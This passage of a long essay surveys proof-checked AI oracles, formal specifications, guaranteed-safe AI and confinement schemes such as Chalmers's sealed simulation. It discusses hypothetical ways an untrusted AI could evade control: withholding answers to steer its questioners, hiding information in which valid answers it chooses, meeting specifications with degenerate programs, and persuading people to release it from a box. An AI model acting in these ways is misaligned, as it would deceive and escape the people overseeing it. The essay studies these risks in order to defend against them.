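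In late November, a French student launched Left to Solve, a website where volunteers lend their AI agents to work on open problems. The site reported 2,616 solutions within days. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, however, its public log includes valid proofs of statements that were mistranslated into Lean.

Leaving out a single word when formalising a theorem can make it false. Fermat's last theorem says that x^n + y^n = z^n has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If the person who formalises it forgets the word "positive", then 0^3 + 1^3 = 1^3 is a counterexample, and a checker will rightly accept a one-line disproof. Anyone who read that line would notice the mistake at once, but someone who saw only the verifier's output of 1 might announce that Fermat was wrong. Hiding the proof protects readers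 from whatever the machine might put in it, but also removes the easiest way to discover an error in the formal statement.

Finding questions worth asking has become a larger part of mathematics in general. Mowshowitz observed after the August results that the barrier is often just asking the right question and giving a model time to work on it. *Mathspocalypse now* (The Week, 2026) reports that some researchers have stopped listing open conjectures at the end of their papers so that AI systems won't pick them up. Defector raises a concern about the supply of new conjectures, because mathematicians used to find them while struggling with old ones. OpenAI could draw on thousands of problems that people had already stated, whereas Bob complained that his own field had hardly any.

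That still seems to be a problem in alignment theory, the study of how to give an AI the aims its builders intend. In *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 forum discussion about mathematicians whose work AI was overtaking, one participant recalled that MIRI used to call alignment more of a mathematical problem than a programming one, before it mostly gave up on finishing its technical programme in time. Another thought many of the remaining problems were too hard to make progress on or not properly defined, and a working mathematician agreed.

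A better prover could help with problems of the first kind. Many of them involve statements about what arbitrary programs will do, which are precise but extremely difficult to prove. The participant's example of the second kind was the "counterlogical", a question about what would follow if some mathematical falsehood were true. An AI might need to work out what would happen if its program chose one action, although the program provably chooses another. That assumption contradicts a provable fact, and anything follows from a contradiction, so a checker would accept both a proof that the action leads to a good outcome and a proof that it leads to a bad one. Somebody has to decide what the question should mean before a proof can settle it, and the participant regarded that as partly a philosophical task.

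Others in the discussion named research groups that they believed did have suitable work for mathematicians. One contributor had just opened a public collection of problems in the mathematics of AI safety. Claude and GPT had generated more than a hundred pages of these problems, in eight research programmes, while he was writing a survey. AI systems now suggest what people should prove about AI, which is close to the arrangement that worried Bob. These models are much weaker than the machine he had in mind, and people can discuss their suggestions in the open. But the collection suggests that researchers are short of good statements to prove and will accept AI's help in finding them.

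### Value short of a pivotal act

Bob dismisses general progress in mathematics because he is looking for one act that ends the danger. Someone who expects many modest improvements to reduce the danger has less reason to apply that test. If the final design is safe, two centuries of mathematics at little risk would be very valuable by any ordinary standard, and some of that mathematics might help people understand AI systems.

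The difficulty is that anyone can use the proofs, including companies trying to make AI more powerful. One participant in *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* argued that mathematics had so far mostly made the situation worse, by advancing what AI can do with little regard for whether people could control it. Another replied that control will depend on understanding very complex mathematical objects. Both may be right, in which case the effect of faster mathematical progress depends on whether work on AI's capabilities or work on controlling it can use that progress sooner.

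Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the calculation in modern AI, and October's papers included a faster method for very large matrices. Doubling the width of the matrices multiplies the work by eight with the schoolbook method, but eventually by less than five with the new one, whose work grows roughly as the width to the power 2.25. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, cites a comment that nobody had yet found a practical case where the method was faster. If someone does, it will help all AI developers, however careful or reckless they are.

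The wave of proofs has also affected mathematicians' careers. The mathematician who started the forum discussion wrote that senior colleagues were leaving for the leading AI companies without having spent five minutes thinking about the risk of human extinction. An oracle that made proofs easy to get could also lead mathematicians to join these companies, even if it never sent a harmful bit.

Yudkowsky generalized the objection in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, arguing that no output of an advanced AI is both something people can check and something that would save the world once checked. Yudkowsky et al. draw a more cautious lesson from the dialogue. They advise people who propose a restricted AI to say exactly how they would use it to save the world, because the details often reveal, as they do in the dialogue, that the plan is unsafe or has no obvious use. Bob considered only the kinds of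 theorems that mathematicians and MIRI's researchers wanted to prove, so the dialogue does not show that every checkable output would fail in the same way.

### The oracle as a SAT solver

A comment on the Arbital page suggests a wider range of uses, describing the oracle as equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver. A SAT (satisfiability) solver tries to find values that make a formula true, as with x, y and z in the example of Christiano's questions.

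The translation works because a checker is itself a calculation on binary digits. For proofs of at most a million digits, say, an engineer could lay the checker out as a circuit of simple gates. Suppose one gate has inputs a and b and should output c = 1 only when both inputs are 1. Three brackets enforce this:

(not a or not b or c) and (a or not c) and (b or not c)

If a and b are both 1, the first bracket requires c = 1. If either is 0, one of the other two requires c = 0. The engineer writes similar brackets for every gate, leaves the digits of the proof as unknowns, and adds a last bracket requiring the circuit's final output to be 1. The formula then has a solution exactly when a valid proof of that length exists. The formula is very long, but its length grows only with the amount of work the checker does.

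The translation also works in reverse. To find out whether a formula has a solution, people can ask the oracle for a proof that it has one. If a solution exists, a fairly short proof can state the values and evaluate each bracket.

The limit on proof length is essential. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn't know*, a forum post about a standard system of arithmetic, explains what an unlimited oracle could do. People could find out whether a program ever stops by asking the oracle whether Peano arithmetic can prove that it does. If the program stops, a proof exists, since the proof can list every step of the run. A reliable "no" would therefore mean that the program runs for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question correctly in every case, so no computer could be an unlimited provability oracle.

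The machine looks much more useful as a SAT solver. Programmers already use SAT solvers to plan timetables and look for faults in circuits, and mathematicians now use them in pure mathematics. According to The Decoder, mathematicians at Carnegie Mellon University solved an open problem about unavoidable patterns in large structures in April 2026 by combining SAT solvers with code from language models and formal proof checking.

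People who want a timetable need the timetable itself, as well as confirmation that a workable one exists. Another comment on the Arbital page points out that they could reconstruct it from yes-or-no answers, as in Christiano's method, if the system always tries its best.

People checking a circuit usually hope that the answer is "no". Engineers who want to replace a slow, trusted circuit with a faster one can write a formula that has a solution exactly when some input makes the two circuits disagree. If the solver answers "yes" and gives that input, anyone can confirm the fault by running both circuits on it. But a "no" without a proof from a solver they distrust is as weak here as in Christiano's scheme, since the solver might have found a fault and not reported it.

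## Asking for programs and designs that come with proofs

An interactive proof could make a "no" from an untrusted oracle almost as reliable as a "yes". In this method, a checker with little computing power exchanges messages with a powerful prover and chooses some of its questions at random. A colour-blind person can use the same idea to find out whether two balls differ in colour. They hold the balls behind their back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, then show them to a friend and ask whether the balls were swapped. If the balls look identical, the friend has to guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

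In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that such exchanges can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, however long the calculation takes. The class includes the questions of whether a formula has a solution and whether it has none.

A 2022 proposal for using an untrusted AI to carry out a pivotal act builds on this result. It cites Christiano's encrypted box and the ZF oracle, but its checker can exchange messages with the AI as well as read a proof. As in Christiano's scheme, people would ask for the shortest solution, with ties broken by numerical order, so that the AI has nothing to choose. Christiano doubted that anyone could prove that no shorter solution exists. But checking every shorter string takes very little memory, so the claim is in PSPACE, and a capable enough AI could prove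 it to the checker interactively.

Shamir's theorem describes which answers a checker can confirm. It doesn't guarantee that an AI can find them, and convincing the checker might take the AI far more computing power than solving the problem. The AI could also withhold selected answers to influence what people ask next, which the proposal's author called a potentially fatal obstacle, though people would no longer mistake its silence for a "no".

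The author thought that proofs of theorems, and software or hardware built to a specification, were clearly achievable but probably not enough for a pivotal act. Molecular machines that manufacture other things might be enough, if somebody could describe them mathematically. A commenter objected that knowing that such a design exists would not help anyone build it. The author replied that further yes-or-no questions would recover the whole design. That answers the complaint that the output is too small, but the author conceded that the main obstacle is that nobody has mathematically defined the questions that matter most.

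### Programs that carry their own proofs

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, wanted to use formal proof to ensure the safety of AI systems that act in the world, rather than to confine one that answers questions. His slides *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) list properties that people might prove about a program before running it, such as that it uses only specified resources, shuts down reliably under specified conditions and improves itself only in specified ways. In *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), he called proof the best current technique for guaranteeing safety.

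Omohundro's paper *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013) argues that rational systems tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and copy themselves. It proposes starting with systems that are limited but provably safe. *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013) develops the plan, in which people use safe systems to build more powerful ones and have strong grounds for confidence at each stage. In *Formal Methods for AI Safety* (2015), he went further, writing that any rigorously correct argument for a system's safety is a mathematical proof.

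In this early plan the system's creators produce the proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, give the job to an AI that nobody has to trust. They adapt proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program arrives with a proof that it meets a specification and the recipient checks the proof before running the program. Producing such code takes four steps:

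1. Discover a method for doing the job.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write a program that uses the method.
4. Prove that the program meets the specification.

An AI can do every step except the second, which Tegmark and Omohundro want people to do, with AI helping to find omissions. People need to understand only the specification and the checker, not the program or the proof. The checker can be as short as 300 lines of code, though the faults in Lean's kernel show that even small checkers need care.

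This answers Bob's question about saving the world better than any theorem in the ZF dialogue does, because people can run a program once they have checked it. Tegmark and Omohundro would begin by protecting nuclear weapons and biological laboratories from AI attacks, then the chips that run AI and the factories that make them. Eventually, powerful chips everywhere would run a program only if it came with a proof that it complied with agreed rules. If that worked, it would be a pivotal act, since nobody could run an unsafe AI on such hardware. But besides the proofs, it would require governments and chip makers around the world to adopt the rules and replace existing equipment.

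Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that no other approach can guarantee safety. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof. If a safety property has no proof, then some situation the axioms allow violates it, and a hostile AI may find that situation. This reasoning is correct for a finite computer but hard to use. The shortest proof might be too long to write down, so failing to find one doesn't show that a system is unsafe. The theorem also covers only the situations the axioms allow, and an engineer's axioms may describe the machine wrongly.

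### A sorting program that doesn't sort

Suppose people want a program that sorts a list of numbers, and they write this specification:

For every position i except the last, output[i] ≤ output[i + 1].

Suppose an AI is asked for a program and a proof that the program's output list is always in order. It could return a program that ignores its input and always produces an empty list. The proof would take one line, since an empty list has no elements to be out of order, and a perfect checker would correctly accept it.

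The obvious repair is to require the output to have the same elements as the input. That wording still needs care, because a program that turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 has arguably kept the same elements. A precise version counts them:

For every number v, v occurs as many times in the output as in the input.

The empty list now fails on the input 7, because 7 occurs once in the input and never in the output. Together, the two conditions allow only one output for each input. The smallest number has to come first, as many times as it occurs, then the next smallest, and so on. For the input 3, 1, 3, the output must be 1, 3, 3.

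This program meets both conditions. It returns an empty list unchanged. For any other list, it sets aside the first number x, sorts the rest the same way, then inserts x just before the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. Given [3, 1, 3], it starts from the end with [3], inserts 1 to get [1, 3], and inserts the other 3 to get [1, 3, 3].

The proof follows the same steps. An empty list is in order and has no numbers to lose. Suppose the program has sorted the rest of the list correctly. Every number before the place where it inserts x is smaller than x, and every number after that place is at least as large, so the new list is in order. The insertion adds one x and changes nothing else, so the counts match. The program therefore works for lists of length one, then two, and so on for every length.

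A program could meet both conditions and still be too slow to be useful. It might try every possible order until it found one that was sorted. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders, which would take up to 77 years to check at a billion per second. People can rule this out by limiting the number of comparisons the program may make. The insertion program never needs more than 190 for twenty numbers.

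| Specification | Unwanted program that meets it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The output is in order | Always returns an empty list | Require the same elements |
| In order, with the same elements | Drops repeated numbers | Count each number |
| In order, with matching counts | Tries every possible order | Limit the comparisons |

These repairs work because anyone who sees an empty list where there should be three numbers knows that something is wrong. The missing condition concerns only the two lists, so it is easy to state. People can also prove that the finished conditions determine the output completely, so no program can satisfy them with a wrong answer.

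### Why nobody can repair "does not harm people" in the same way

A surgical robot that never moves satisfies the specification "the robot injures nobody", just as the empty list satisfied the first specification for sorting. If its designers also require it to perform the operation the patient needs, no robot can satisfy the specification, because surgery involves cutting people. They could allow cuts that leave the patient better off than she would otherwise be, but then they have to define "otherwise". If they compare the operation with doing nothing, a robot that saves a patient's life but carelessly leaves her unable to walk can still meet the specification. If they compare it with the best possible operation, nearly every operation counts as harm.

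"Better off" is no easier to define. The designers need a rule for weighing pain against years of life, and what the patient wants against what her doctors think is good for her. People disagree about such cases even when they know all the facts. The designers can keep adding conditions, but they have no proof that the conditions are enough, as they have for the two conditions that determine a sorted list.

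Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, acknowledge most of this. They cite attempts to define harm formally, but note that the word is vague and that whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. Someone might instead require a chatbot never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but verifying that would take a reliable way to read its beliefs, which nobody has for large neural networks. Another option is to use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of hospital visits. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a substitute that tracks harm well in ordinary life can stop doing so once a powerful system optimises for it. For example, a system could reduce hospital visits by making hospitals harder to reach.

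They reply that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what a system should do. This is fair, but it shows only that the problem is widespread. Tegmark and Omohundro reply more practically that one can begin with properties that are easy to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. But a computer that admits nobody has this property, so somebody also has to specify that legitimate users can get in.

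### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a general scheme with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

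The paper's examples show how much the world model matters. One is translating a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to do what the old one did and avoid certain security faults, and the world model only has to cover possible inputs and what an attacker can do. Another is an AI that proposes ways to stabilise the climate. Its specification refers to the health of ecosystems, and its world model has to predict how the whole climate system would respond. The verifier's task is similar in form in both examples, and the climate example is difficult almost entirely because of its specification and world model.

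Dalrymple and colleagues suggest supplying the proofs by training an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. This is close to the mathematics oracle that opens Bostrom's chapter, but here it is one component of a larger system. The paper cites Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's work on oracles when it discusses boxes, but doesn't present its theorem prover as derived from that work.

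| Scheme | What people receive | Connection with the early oracle proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro's plan of 2013 | Limited systems with safety proofs | Resembles them; Omohundro thanks Bostrom and Sandberg for discussions |
| The 2022 proposal | Yes-or-no answers that build up a design | Cites Christiano and the ZF oracle directly |
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Programs with proofs | Cites none of them, and traces itself to Omohundro's 2013 paper |
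| Dalrymple and colleagues | Outputs verified against a world model | Cites *Thinking inside the box* and *Superintelligence* |

So the approach has at least two origins. Only the 2022 proposal was meant to improve the boxed oracle. The better-known schemes come mainly from formal verification, the branch of computer science concerned with proving programs correct.

### Proofs about the physical world

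A proof about a machine shows that the machine will meet its specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The checker can confirm this without establishing whether the model is accurate. Omohundro warned in his 2011 slides that proofs are only as good as the model.

Andrew Dickson centred a 2024 critique on this. His example is the landing of the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers formally verified that the design of the landing software had no errors of certain kinds, but they proved nothing about broken transistors, the Martian atmosphere or whether the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect verification of the software would leave about 80% of the risk.

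He thinks biology is much further out of reach. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, which was close to the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, and predicting precisely what a new virus would do to it would require knowing its exact starting state and simulating it for years. Even if a DNA synthesis machine came with a proof of safety, its owner would have to confirm that the physical machine matches the one in the proof, down to the wiring.

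Nora Ammann, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that a model can be safe to rely on without being exact. For example, it can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that could happen, plus some things that could not. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people the same way. The model would include a range of behaviour rather than predict what a person will do, and the proof would have to hold for the whole range.

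A system may have to act very cautiously for its safety to be provable. Suppose a driverless car must never hit a pedestrian, and its model allows anyone on the pavement to run into the road at 3 metres per second at any moment. The pavement is 2 metres from the car's path, and the car can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. At 10 metres per second, or 36 kilometres per hour, the car takes two seconds to stop, and a pedestrian could cover 6 metres in that time, so the proof fails. The car must be able to stop before anyone covers 2 metres, which limits it to about 12 kilometres per hour. A less cautious model would permit a normal speed, but somebody would have to justify assuming that pedestrians don't suddenly run into the road, even though some do.

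Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who turned down an offer to co-author *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, doubts that the compromise can work. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he says he likes formal verification but complains that many papers claim too much. Replying to Ammann, he called it "risible" to suggest that overapproximations could be both sound and informative enough to be useful. He thought monitoring systems while they run was an excellent idea, but added that nobody who believed in the guarantee would see any point in it. This second criticism is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the model, and even people who trust the proof have a reason to watch for signs that the model is wrong. But it does suggest that "guaranteed safe" is a misleading name.

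A footnote in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* shows how quickly errors in a model can add up. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan with a perfect proof covering n steps is safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose a machine takes one step per second and ε is one in a million. The limit is 99.6% for an hour and 92% for a day, but practically zero for a year. The proof then no longer offers any assurance, though the machine won't necessarily fail within the year. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest verifying a system for a short period and shutting it down, or switching to a simpler backup, unless a new proof is ready in time.

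The formula also assumes that ε remains small for the plan the AI chooses. A planner that searches millions of plans for one the model rates as excellent may favour plans the model is wrong about, just as a malicious prover would look for faults in a proof checker.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), worried that a safety proof could become irrelevant the next time physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current physics is extremely accurate under ordinary conditions, and that a specification can forbid the system from creating any other conditions. Errors in physical theory are probably the smallest difficulty. Even a perfect theory of particles would not reveal which molecules are in a particular patient's cells.

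### A list in place of a definition

The advocates' claims have changed under criticism, for example about DNA synthesis. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI for biochemical design would produce only designs that were provably safe for humans. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* likewise described an AI that could verify the risk of a given sequence. In a comment on Ammann's reply, Omohundro said that he and Tegmark had never meant that the system would work out which sequences are safe. He said a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the synthesis machine cannot make any others.

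This is a much better specification because "the sequence is on the list" is as precise as "the output is in order" and mentions neither people nor harm. The board still has to judge what is harmful, and it can make mistakes, but the specification doesn't define harm, so a program cannot exploit an ambiguity in the definition. The drawback is that the machine will reject every useful sequence the board hasn't considered.

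Ammann defends a more ambitious proposal for viruses. People could check whether any of a virus's proteins might let it enter a human cell, and reject the virus if so, without simulating a whole body. She accepts that this would also exclude some valuable gene therapies. The check covers only one way a sequence can cause harm, and it depends on protein models that need experimental validation.

Ammann also uses uniqueness to limit what an untrusted AI can hide in its answer. If a proof shows that a solution is correct and that no other solution exists, the AI can only give that solution or decline, so it controls at most one bit. The sorted list is unique in this sense, but the sorting program isn't, because many different programs produce the same lists. Where uniqueness is too strict a requirement, she would limit how many acceptable answers the AI can choose from. One reader asked what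 share of economically valuable work would allow proofs of both correctness and uniqueness. Ammann gives no figure in her post, but she excludes chatbots and most problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends electricity grids, supply chains and software.

### AI that writes verified software

Software is the most promising of these, because a mathematical description fits a computer's behaviour much more closely than a pedestrian's. People had already verified substantial programs by hand. One was seL4, the core of an operating system, which Tegmark and Omohundro said took a "gargantuan effort" to verify. They expected AI to do such work quickly. In 2022 the best system they knew of could prove 82.6% of a standard set of theorems, up from 56.5% two years earlier.

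In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a small demonstration with a neural network that had learned to add numbers by a method nobody knew. An automatic process extracted the method from the network as a Python program. The researchers then translated the program into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. Addition is an easy case because people already knew how to specify and perform it.

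Bursuc and colleagues (2025), including Tegmark, ran a much larger test in *A benchmark for vericoding*. They gave language models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs) and 27% in Lean. On an easier task, where the program already exists and the model only has to help Dafny verify it, the best result had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

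Those models are now more than a year old, and the figures probably badly understate what AI can do today, given the millions of lines of Lean that Claude wrote for the Riemann hypothesis. The figures also measure only whether a program met its specification, so a program that returned an empty list would count as a success if the specification allowed it. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining risk lies in the specifications, the one part of the work that Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to leave to people.

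### Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to build the whole scheme has already changed direction because AI improved so fast. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, set up its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple. The original plan was for people and advanced AI to build a "gatekeeper" together, an AI that would understand the consequences of another AI's actions and keep it within agreed limits.

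The programme's Technical Area 2 was to develop the machine learning for this. DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) lists a budget of £18 million for a single team to lead its second phase. ARIA stopped the competition shortly before the deadline for applications and explained its decision in November (ARIA, 2025). Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected. After seeing the last four or five leading models, he was also convinced that many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop would soon arrive anyway.

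ARIA moved its effort to Technical Area 1, which covers the mathematical tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs. In 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* named cybersecurity and microelectronics as likely first applications. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Ammann, by then the programme's director, wrote a new version of its thesis. *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an overview of the wider field, estimates that the field has the equivalent of 10 to 100 full-time researchers.

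The change reflects confidence in AI's ability to produce proofs, but it also narrows the goal to problems that people know how to specify. Hatfield-Dodds agreed that better software security would be valuable, but denied that it amounted to a plan for AI safety. Another participant in the discussion disagreed, arguing that the leading AI companies could not yet stop a determined government from stealing their models, and that a developer's precautions achieve little if a thief can run the model without them.

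## Keeping the system ignorant of people, from sealed worlds to STEM AI

Proof checkers and formal specifications protect people from wrong answers, however much knowledge the system has. The fourth premise is that ignorance can also protect people, because a system without knowledge of how they think should have difficulty deceiving them, whatever its goals. The philosopher David Chalmers hoped to keep an AI ignorant in this way by raising it inside a simulated world. Later researchers proposed training AI only on subjects that don't involve people.

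### A world without red pills

Chalmers presented his idea in a talk in 2009 and developed it in a paper the next year. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report on the talk, he considered four ways to build ever more intelligent systems. He thought direct programming "really hard" and learning "still hard", and he doubted that an emulated human brain could be extended much further. He thought the most promising way was simulated evolution, which could run inside a virtual reality that people create and monitor. He also considered this the safest way, because people could study the results before letting them affect anything outside.

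He called the ideal a leakproof singularity, "singularity" being a common name for runaway growth in machine intelligence. One of his rules was "no red pills", named after the pill that takes people out of the simulated world in *The Matrix*. Under this rule, the laws of the virtual world should allow no action that leads out of it.

In the 2010 paper, Chalmers conceded that a perfect seal would be pointless, because an AI that has no effect on people is of no use to them. Merely watching it also lets some information out. He expected that a superintelligence that could talk to its observers, or read what people have written, would learn enough psychology to persuade somebody to release it. So he added that people should not communicate with the systems and should tell them as little as possible about the outside world.

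Some information gets in anyway, because people design the virtual world and its quirks reveal something about how they think. Chalmers concluded that confinement would almost certainly fail against a superintelligence that wanted to leave. Confinement might hold earlier, weaker systems long enough for people to examine them, which he thought safer than building them with bodies in our own world.

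The scheme would also take a great deal of computing power, because it simulates a detailed physical world. A version that needs less would give the world simple physics and run its inhabitants' minds separately, as video games do. Inhabitants who examined their own bodies would then find no brains, and Chalmers expected them to conclude that mind and matter are different substances. If the inhabitants were conscious, switching off the simulation would be a form of genocide, so he suggested slowing it down instead.

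The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replied in 2012 with a detailed study of confinement. He traced the problem to Butler Lampson, who asked in 1973 how to stop a program from leaking the confidential data it processes. Yampolskiy argued that people should never release the AI, even if they had reason to think it benign. Chalmers was unsure, because somebody will probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and he would prefer the first one to be benign. The disagreement matters less for a mathematics oracle, because its owners want only its answers and so have no reason to release it.

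Also in 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom remarked that people who ask an oracle only technical questions can deny it detailed knowledge of themselves. Mathematics suits this purpose better than a virtual world does. The designers of Chalmers's virtual world must invent a whole physics, and every choice they make may reveal something about them. A theorem prover needs only axioms, and beings with quite different bodies might well choose similar ones. Most of what it could learn about people would come from whatever else its owners supplied, such as the theorems they chose, the names in their libraries and the examples in their textbooks.

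### How much a strong reasoner could infer

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, published in May 2008, is the best-known argument that such scraps might be enough. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim by a factor of exactly 256, one each second. The direction of each change gives one binary digit. After about seven weeks the message stops at 4,194,304 digits, which people arrange as a grid of 512 by 256 cells with 32 digits in each. Ten years later a second grid arrives, and the differences between the two show objects in motion.

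After several more grids, scientists have worked out much of the physics of another universe, in which our own is apparently a simulation. Its inhabitants think far more slowly than people do and badly underestimate them. People learn the inhabitants' psychology from their later messages and eventually gain power over them. The humans in the story correspond to a boxed AI, and the aliens to its makers.

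The argument relies on the fact that one more binary digit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. Twenty digits could therefore single out one hypothesis among about a million equally likely ones, and the first grid could single out one among 2^4,194,304. This limit is too high to be reassuring.

To reach the limit, a reasoner would have to consider every hypothesis that a computer could represent, which requires infinite computing power. Yudkowsky acknowledges this assumption and notes that his fictional scientists fall far short of the limit, although they have a planet full of geniuses and ten years to study each grid. He also claims, more boldly, that an ideal reasoner with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple.

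The computational physicist who blogs as titotal disputed the webcam example in 2023, starting with Newtonian gravity. Suppose a video shows two 0.1-kilogram apples falling side by side, half a metre apart. Newton's law gives an attraction between them of roughly 3 × 10^−12 newtons, which would move each apple about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. The apples visibly accelerate towards the ground but not towards each other, so to somebody who has never heard of the Earth, the video looks like evidence against the theory that masses attract.

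The simplest explanation of the video might be that the ground pulls on everything equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. A reasoner could think of Newton's law, but it would have to assume an enormous unseen mass, and nothing in the frames would favour the correct formula over many others. Physicists separated these possibilities by building special equipment and isolating one variable at a time. The blog post shows pictures of an apple and some grass, then says that both are computer graphics made without any law of gravity. A reasoner that deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about where they came from.

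titotal accepts that a real AI would have much more to work with than two or three frames. The useful point for an oracle is that the amount of information matters less than what the information is about, and *That Alien Message* itself grants that a digit says nothing about a quantity with which it has no correlation. A thousand formal questions of a thousand characters each would come to eight million binary digits, nearly twice the length of the first grid. Almost all of them would be about mathematics. Some might suggest that the questioners count in tens, prefer short proofs, or have recently become interested in a particular cipher.

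Knowing what would persuade a particular engineer is much harder, because the prover would need observations of people reacting to things, and a stream of theorem statements contains hardly any. Its owners would supply such observations if they reported which proofs they liked or rewrote their questions after each answer.

In the ZF dialogue, Bob worries that the AI could also learn about people from its own code. A program written by hand contains its programmers' habits, shortcuts and mistakes, and a system that could read it and had plenty of spare computing power might learn a lot about them. But a modern neural network consists mostly of numbers adjusted by training, which the network does not normally receive as input. Those numbers reflect human psychology mainly to the extent that the training data did, so Bob's worry applies more to the training data of today's systems than to their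 code.

Current systems are also very far from the theoretical limit. A child learns to speak from a few tens of millions of words, whereas language models read trillions. This gives some reassurance about what a system could deduce from a few formal questions, but not about a system that has already read the Internet.

### Agents inside a perfect predictor

In 2016 Christiano put forward a stranger argument, according to which a predictor could come under hostile influence even if nobody told it anything about people. It concerns the Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, an idealised way to assign probabilities before seeing any evidence. Mark Xu gives a plain account in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. The prior considers every possible program and gives more weight to shorter ones:

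weight of a string x = the sum of 2^(−length in bits) over all programs that print x

A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth. Predicting what follows 0101 means comparing the weights of 01010 and 01011. If those were 0.003 and 0.001, the next digit would have a 75% chance of being 0.

The formula ignores how long a program runs. Suppose somebody uses the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program simulates the person and the room. Another simulates the whole universe from its beginning and picks out the keyboard, which takes far more computation but may need a shorter description of the starting conditions. A third simulates a simpler universe whose inhabitants are simulating ours.

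Those inhabitants might have aims of their own. If they worked out that someone elsewhere was using the prior to make decisions, they could make their world produce accurate predictions for a long time, and then a false one when an important decision depended on it. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe that produces intelligent life, based partly on how briefly programmers can write Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The observations leading up to an important decision might amount to a million bytes, so specifying such a universe would add very little length by comparison.

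This is an extreme form of Yudkowsky's reply to Legg, that a predictor which searches among arbitrary programs might run one containing an agent. Keeping the system ignorant of people gives no protection here, because the agents arise from the search and could learn about us by simulating our world, even if the designers never mention people.

Critics have questioned whether the simulated inhabitants could carry out such a plan. They cannot see what their program prints, so they would have to guess which part of their world it reads. A program that prints 1 when a certain cell is on may be just as short as one that prints 0 when that cell is on. Xu assumes that copying a cell's value is simpler than reversing it, and expects the inhabitants to try the simplest channels first. Whether copying is simpler depends on the kind of machine that runs the programs.

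The more basic objection is that no computer can calculate the prior. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that the argument relies on this uncomputable limit and that practical approximations might be completely fine. One alternative, the speed prior, in effect divides each program's weight by its running time, which would penalise programs that wait for intelligent life to evolve. However, Xu also reports Hubinger's argument that a fast program could still find and run a dangerous one.

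A reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* thinks the danger extends to neural networks. In the reviewer's opinion, it requires only an AI that prefers simple explanations, frames its hypotheses in terms of its own observations, and is clever enough to work out who might be simulating it. The AI would then adjust its behaviour to suit the supposed simulators. This argument doesn't need infinite computing power, but it replaces a mathematical definition with an informal account of how a very capable AI would reason. The reviewer doesn't estimate how capable the AI would have to be, and nothing known about present systems suggests that they are close.

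A theorem prover would be fairly well protected even if the argument were right, because its output still has to pass the checker. Like Christiano's genie, the hypothetical agents could only withhold proofs or choose among valid ones.

### The case against human models

In 2019 Ramana Kumar, of DeepMind and MIRI, and Scott Garrabrant, of MIRI, gave more practical reasons for keeping an AI ignorant of people. Their *Thoughts on Human Models* uses "human model" broadly, for any representation of what people want, approve of or think. Most proposals for safe AI depended on such models because their designers hoped the system would learn human values. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more practical work on systems that function without human models.

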